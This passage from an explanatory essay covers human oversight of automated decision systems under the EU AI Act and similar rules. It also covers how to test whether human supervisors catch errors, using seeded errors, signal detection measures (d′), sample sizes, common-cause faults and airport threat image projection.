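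Article 14 doesn't apply yet, so nobody can judge how it works in practice. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

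### Two people for one face

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a database for a face from a security camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is the closest the article comes to requiring that reviewers be shown the evidence, because it's hard to see how someone could verify a match without looking at both pictures.

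If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But a search through a million faces returns the most similar ones, so a false match often looks convincing to everybody. If the same lookalikes fool both checkers, the second adds little and the rate stays near one in ten. A check that doesn't depend on the face, such as whether the person was at work at the time, would help more than a second look at the same pictures.

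According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to detention or deportation.

### Can a law make people aware of automation bias?

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 of the AI Act appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain the choice.

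They mainly criticize the Act for placing the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. The Act requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system, to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias appears at the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system. Even if the provider puts a warning on every screen, the deployer may give each official only two minutes per case. The deployer must assign people with the right skills, but Article 14 doesn't require the deployer to make them aware of the bias.

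The duty would also be hard to enforce. To show that an official relied too much on a system, a regulator would normally need to know the right decision, and many decisions, such as which of two applicants to hire, may have no agreed answer. Even when there is one, a single mistake doesn't show whether the official deferred to the machine or would have made the same mistake alone.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold providers and deployers accountable. This would probably change what companies do. In the Berlin experiments, students who had seen the aid fail made fewer errors than those who had only heard a warning. A standard based on this research would require practice with real failures, which only the deployer can easily organize, and rely less on warnings.

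The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a more demanding test. Its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* calls oversight meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. An official who understands every output but never catches an error would fail that test, though they might satisfy much of Article 14. The paper doesn't interpret the law, so it doesn't change what the Act requires.

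Much of the EDPS paper concerns assumptions that often prove false, such as that a person who may overrule a system will feel free to do so. Some officials fear being blamed if they overrule the system and it later proves right, and others have no power to overrule it. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no authority to change how it applied the algorithm.

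The EDPS also suggests that organizations should treat a system as if it were deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. That would stop an agency from counting an official's click as a safeguard merely because a person made it.

Its advice on displays is less convincing. It recommends confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision, but a confidence score can hide a conflict between sources, as "67% hostile" did. It also suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when someone's income records conflict with what they declared. This would help more, because the official would then know which two documents to compare, provided they can open both.

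### Weapons and target lists

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, including weapons whose own software finds and ranks possible targets for the operator. A separate planning platform that recommends targets, as Maven does, probably falls outside the directive, which regulates weapon systems. Even where the directive applies, it requires controls that trained operators can readily understand but doesn't specify what evidence they must see about a target. A planner could choose the Minab school from an out-of-date entry and still use a missile that fully complies with the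 directive.

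## How to test whether a supervisor can catch errors

None of these laws sets out how to measure whether a supervisor notices wrong results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that someone has warned the supervisor about automation bias. Or researchers can observe supervisors at work and count how many wrong outputs the supervisors detect and overrule.

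The checklist takes little effort, but a supervisor who has never caught an error could pass it. An experiment tests directly whether a supervisor can catch errors, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not hold in another office or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest experiments when a checklist gives an unclear result. That probably relies too much on the checklist, which can also give a clear but wrong result.

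### Planting the errors

To test whether a supervisor can catch errors, testers place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the system's output. They first list the ways the system can fail. For sensor fusion, much of this list can come from Hofmann and Jameson's performance measures, which include false tracks, missing tracks, wrong classifications and reports attached to the wrong track. Their scenarios also vary in difficulty. In one, the targets' paths cross repeatedly, and in another, targets manoeuvre very close together, as they might in a mountain pass. A test needs both easy and hard cases because a supervisor may easily notice swapped labels on two lone aircraft but miss the same swap in a tight formation.

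The table gives examples based on the earlier cases.

| Kind of failure | Seeded error | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False track | An aircraft symbol with nothing behind it | An empty infrared image |
| Swapped identity | Friendly and hostile labels exchanged after two tracks cross | Identification replies from before the crossing |
| Old data | A building with a label that is ten years out of date | A recent satellite picture |
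| Double counting | One patrol report entered twice | The record of sources |
| Omission | An interview summary without the list of names | The transcript |
| Shared fault | A navigation error that shifts both the track and the map | A position from a separate navigation system |

Testers can easily forget to include omissions, because there is nothing on the screen to alter. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites the study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

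Testers should also vary where and when the clue appears. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that supervisors detect less when the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. The Gettysburg's crew had all three problems. Testers could recreate them in a simulator by putting the contradictory reading on another ship's display, or by delivering it thirty seconds after the contact appears.

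Next, the testers randomly assign supervisors to groups with similar experience and give each group a different level of access, from the result alone to an independent channel. Every group reviews the same cases. If the group with raw evidence catches many more errors than the group with only the result, the evidence is useful and supervisors are using it. If both groups do badly, the testers can look at what the supervisors opened and how long they had.

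A test can also vary how much access the supervisor has. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one figure in the companies' accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. A person might get bored before the ninth lookup, so the result doesn't transfer directly to people. But the same design could be used to measure how many more errors a caseworker catches with each extra five minutes.

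The test's time limit and workload have to match the real job. The time limit has to include the time files take to load. A watch officer who normally answers the radio while checking tracks should have to answer it during the test too.

### Catches, false alarms and d′

Suppose one supervisor catches 80% of the errors planted in a test and another catches 30%. The first may have better evidence, or may just reject more results, right or wrong. To find out, testers have to include correct results and record how often each supervisor rejects them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for people who work with AI in which candidates must catch errors and leave correct statements alone. The test includes true but surprising statements among the errors, because counting only the errors caught "rewards suspicion".

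The share of correct decisions isn't a good measure of whether a supervisor can catch errors. If 2% of results are wrong, a supervisor who approves everything without looking is right 98% of the time.

Signal detection theory offers a better measure. It assumes that every result gives the supervisor some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong results look more suspicious on average, but there is some overlap, so the supervisor has to pick a cut-off and object to anything above it. The distance between the two averages is called d′ ("d-prime"):

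d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the supervisor can't tell wrong results from right ones.

If both supervisors reject 10% of correct results, the first has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and the second has a d′ of −0.52 + 1.28, or about 0.8. The table also shows what would happen if each supervisor objected more readily without any new evidence.

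| Supervisor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| First, quicker to object | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Second, quicker to object | 80% | 53% | 0.8 |

A manager could therefore get the second supervisor to catch 80% of errors just by telling them to be more suspicious, but the supervisor would then reject more than half of the correct results. In 10,000 results of which 200 are wrong, both supervisors would catch 160 errors. The first would also reject 980 correct results, and the second about 5,200. No office could investigate that many objections, and people would soon ignore them.

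The best cut-off for objecting depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. When 2% of results are wrong, correct results outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1. By the formula Peh and colleagues use, the supervisor should then object whenever the evidence points even slightly towards an error only if a missed error does at least 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. A target list could easily meet that condition, since a missed error can kill people, while a false alarm wastes some hours of work.

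In small tests, d′ often needs a correction. Someone who catches ten errors out of ten has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The formula also assumes that impressions of right and wrong results follow bell curves of the same width, which may not be true in a real job.

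### How many errors a test needs

If a supervisor's true catch rate is 90%, the chance of catching 29 errors in a row is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. A run of 29 catches therefore supports a rate above 90% at 95% confidence. For a catch rate r, the number needed is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(r), rounded up

Peh and colleagues use this formula to limit the chance that a candidate passes their test by copying the AI's answer, but it also applies to missed errors.

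| Catches in a row, with no misses | Supported catch rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 54% |
| 10 | Above 74% |
| 29 | Above 90% |
| 59 | Above 95% |
| 299 | Above 99% |

If the supervisor misses one error, the number of seeded errors needed to show a 90% catch rate rises from 29 to 46. Each kind of failure also needs its own test, because catching 29 false tracks doesn't show that a supervisor would notice a swapped identity. Testing six kinds would take at least 174 seeded errors. If one result in 50 is wrong, as in the example above, the supervisor would have to review 8,700 results, which would take 290 hours at two minutes each.

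Twenty supervisors could split the work and spend about two days each, but the result would then describe the group, and one careless supervisor could go unnoticed among 19 careful ones. The formula also assumes that the catches are independent, so catching 29 versions of the same mistake is much weaker evidence than catching 29 different ones.

Comparing levels of access can take far fewer seeded errors if the difference in catch rates is large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 30% and 80%, each group needs to review about 15 seeded errors. Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% takes about 290 per group.

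### When one fault misleads both

Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time and its supervisor misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, 2% × 20% = 0.4% of results are wrong and get through. But suppose half of the system's errors come from an input that also misleads the supervisor, such as a faulty navigation feed, and the supervisor misses all of those:

1% × 100% + 1% × 20% = 1.2%

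Three times as many errors get through. A second supervisor who uses the same feed would cut the total only to 1.04%.

If testers alter only the displayed result and leave the evidence intact, they will measure a miss rate of 20% when the real one is 60%. To include common-cause errors, they have to put some faults into the inputs that the system and the supervisor share. Supervisors without an independent channel should miss nearly all of these faults.

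Machine and human errors can also be linked in a less obvious way, when the cases that fool a stricter machine are harder for people too. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of faces to 801 untrained volunteers. Most pairs were of different people whom one of four commercial face-recognition programs would have accepted as the same person at some security setting. The volunteers accepted fewer than 10% of the false matches that got past only a loose setting, but more than 20% of those that got past a much stricter one. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, fell from 1.81 to 1.24.

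The strict setting still lets through far fewer false matches than the loose one, even if reviewers miss twice the share, because the program makes roughly a hundredth as many. But testers who seed easy lookalikes will overestimate how well reviewers handle the errors that a good program still makes. The volunteers also didn't know what the program had decided, and knowing might have made them accept more false matches.

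With the strictest matches, the miss rate also varied nearly twofold among the four programs, although the programs were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider how well people catch a program's errors as well as how many it makes, which seems sensible wherever a human check is part of the safety case.

### Why rare errors get through

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers mixed 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. WBUR (2011) reports that the radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it. One of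 the researchers warned against taking the 30% as the hospital's normal miss rate, because the study was meant to compare the two figures.

The effect can be much larger for very rare items. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If a fusion system swaps two identities once in a thousand tracks, those swaps would fall into the rarer group.

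The evidence people see may be just as good when errors are rare as when they are common. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically lowers false alarms as well as catches, which suggests that people become more reluctant to report anything and give up the search sooner. The first supervisor above has a d′ of 2.1. If months of correct results made that supervisor so reluctant that false alarms fell from 10% to 1%, the catch rate would fall from 80% to 42% with no change in d′.

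Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote among seven students did slightly worse than one student. The students all leaned towards "not cancerous", so voting reinforced the error.

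Epping and colleagues ran an experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. One third of the images were test items, and participants learned the right answer after each one. The share of cancerous cells in the remaining images stayed at 20%. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells among the test items from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms.

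Planting errors to test a supervisor changes the behavior the test is supposed to measure. A supervisor who sees a planted error every ten minutes will probably be more alert than one who sees a real error every month. Testers who want to measure normal performance have to keep the error rate close to the real one, which makes the test long. An organization that wants to keep its supervisors alert can permanently plant errors more often, as airports do with baggage screeners.

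### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without the added picture. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few fake threats must take extra training.

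In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied 1.2 million of these tests at one European airport over four years. They compared 468 screeners' scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fake threats also caught more real items. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

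Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the fake threats, so their scores on the fake threats were too high. A score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would stop 90% of real bombs, but it is useful for comparing screeners or tracking changes.

Comparing individual screeners also takes many tests. At first, about 100 fake threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but by the last six months the number had risen to 189. For a comparison reliable enough to decide someone's job, it had risen from 357 to 728, and no screener had seen that many. The required numbers rose because average scores had increased, leaving less difference between screeners. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognize the pictures.

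The airport's system couldn't provide a false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water. Without that rate, Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d′, so a rising score could mean either that screeners were getting better at spotting threats or that they were rejecting more bags.

### The alarm and the operator as one system

Many supervisors rely on an alarm to tell them when to look. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse automatic monitors together with the people they alert in cockpits, power plants and automated factories. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, likewise recommend the theory as a common measure for a person, a machine or both combined.

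Suppose an alarm sounds for 90% of wrong results and 5% of correct ones. When it sounds, the supervisor rejects 95% of the wrong results and 40% of the correct ones. When it is silent, the supervisor hardly looks, and rejects 10% of the wrong results and 1% of the correct ones. For the pair:

catches = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 86.5%

false alarms = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.0%

The supervisor and alarm together have a d′ of 3.0, compared with 2.9 for the alarm alone. The supervisor removed some false alarms but also dismissed some real errors, and so added very little ability to distinguish errors from correct outputs. A test using only cases where the alarm sounded would have given the supervisor a catch rate of 95%. The test must also include errors that the alarm misses, as in the Berlin experiments with missed faults, because the organization most needs a person to catch those.

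In principle, a person and a machine can do better together than either can alone. If their errors are independent and each shares how strong the evidence looks, the best possible combined d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. A person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could reach about 3.4. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance fell well short of this ideal and was closest to the two least efficient of the seven strategies compared. They performed about the same whether the aid gave only an answer or also indicated how strong the evidence was.

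Testers should measure the machine alone, the person alone and the two together. If the pair does no better than the machine, the organization can't count the supervisor as a safeguard, even if the supervisor catches an occasional error.

### Failures nobody thought to plant

Testers can plant only errors they have thought of. Before the Minab strike, someone testing Central Command's reviewers might have included an old satellite image, but probably not a correction stored in a tool with no link to the target database. Litvak also acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the 100 planted errors resemble those in real papers.

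Organizations can add each real incident, near miss and successful appeal to their list of failures. They can also have a separate team recheck a random sample of approved results against the original evidence. Finding no errors in 299 results supports an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, by the same formula as before. With the shared navigation fault, where 1.2% of results are wrong after review, the team could expect to find three or four errors in a sample of that size. But it would need position data from a different source, or it would approve the same errors again.

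### Operators who recognize the test

Supervisors may also learn to spot the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, examined this with 83 professional screeners and 600 fake threats from an airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The odd angles made threats slightly easier to find. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

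The choice of bags mattered more. The software often put threats in nearly empty bags or among loose items in a tray, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide one. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out these easy images, the catch rate was about ten percentage points lower. An organization that seeds errors in AI summaries could make the same mistake by changing a date on the first page when real errors tend to appear much later in the document.

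Buser and colleagues also note that when the system reports that a suspicious object isn't a fake threat, a screener who has only ever seen fake ones may assume the bag is safe. They recommend continuing covert tests partly for this reason, since those use real objects and carry no label.

### Seeding errors in live operations

In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's main airport saw what looked like a bomb on the X-ray screen. It was a test image, but the software failed to identify it as one, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*. Staff searched the bags by hand and found nothing, as Schneier (2006) explains in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours. No planes left for more than an hour, and arriving flights were at least 90 minutes late.

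The screener had done the job correctly, and the airport lost only time because the planted error was a false threat and the response was to stop. On a warship, the response to a false threat may be to fire a missile. A planted "friendly" label could be just as dangerous on a hostile aircraft. Crews should encounter such errors in simulators or recordings of real operations, where they can't hurt anyone.

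Live seeding is more reasonable when someone can hold back the decision. The Home Office could remove one important answer from an asylum summary, wait for the caseworker's draft decision, and then restore the answer before anything reached the claimant. It would need a person to keep a separate list of the altered cases and block each letter until the caseworker had seen the correct summary. If software did the blocking and failed as it did in Atlanta, a claimant could lose an asylum claim because of a test.
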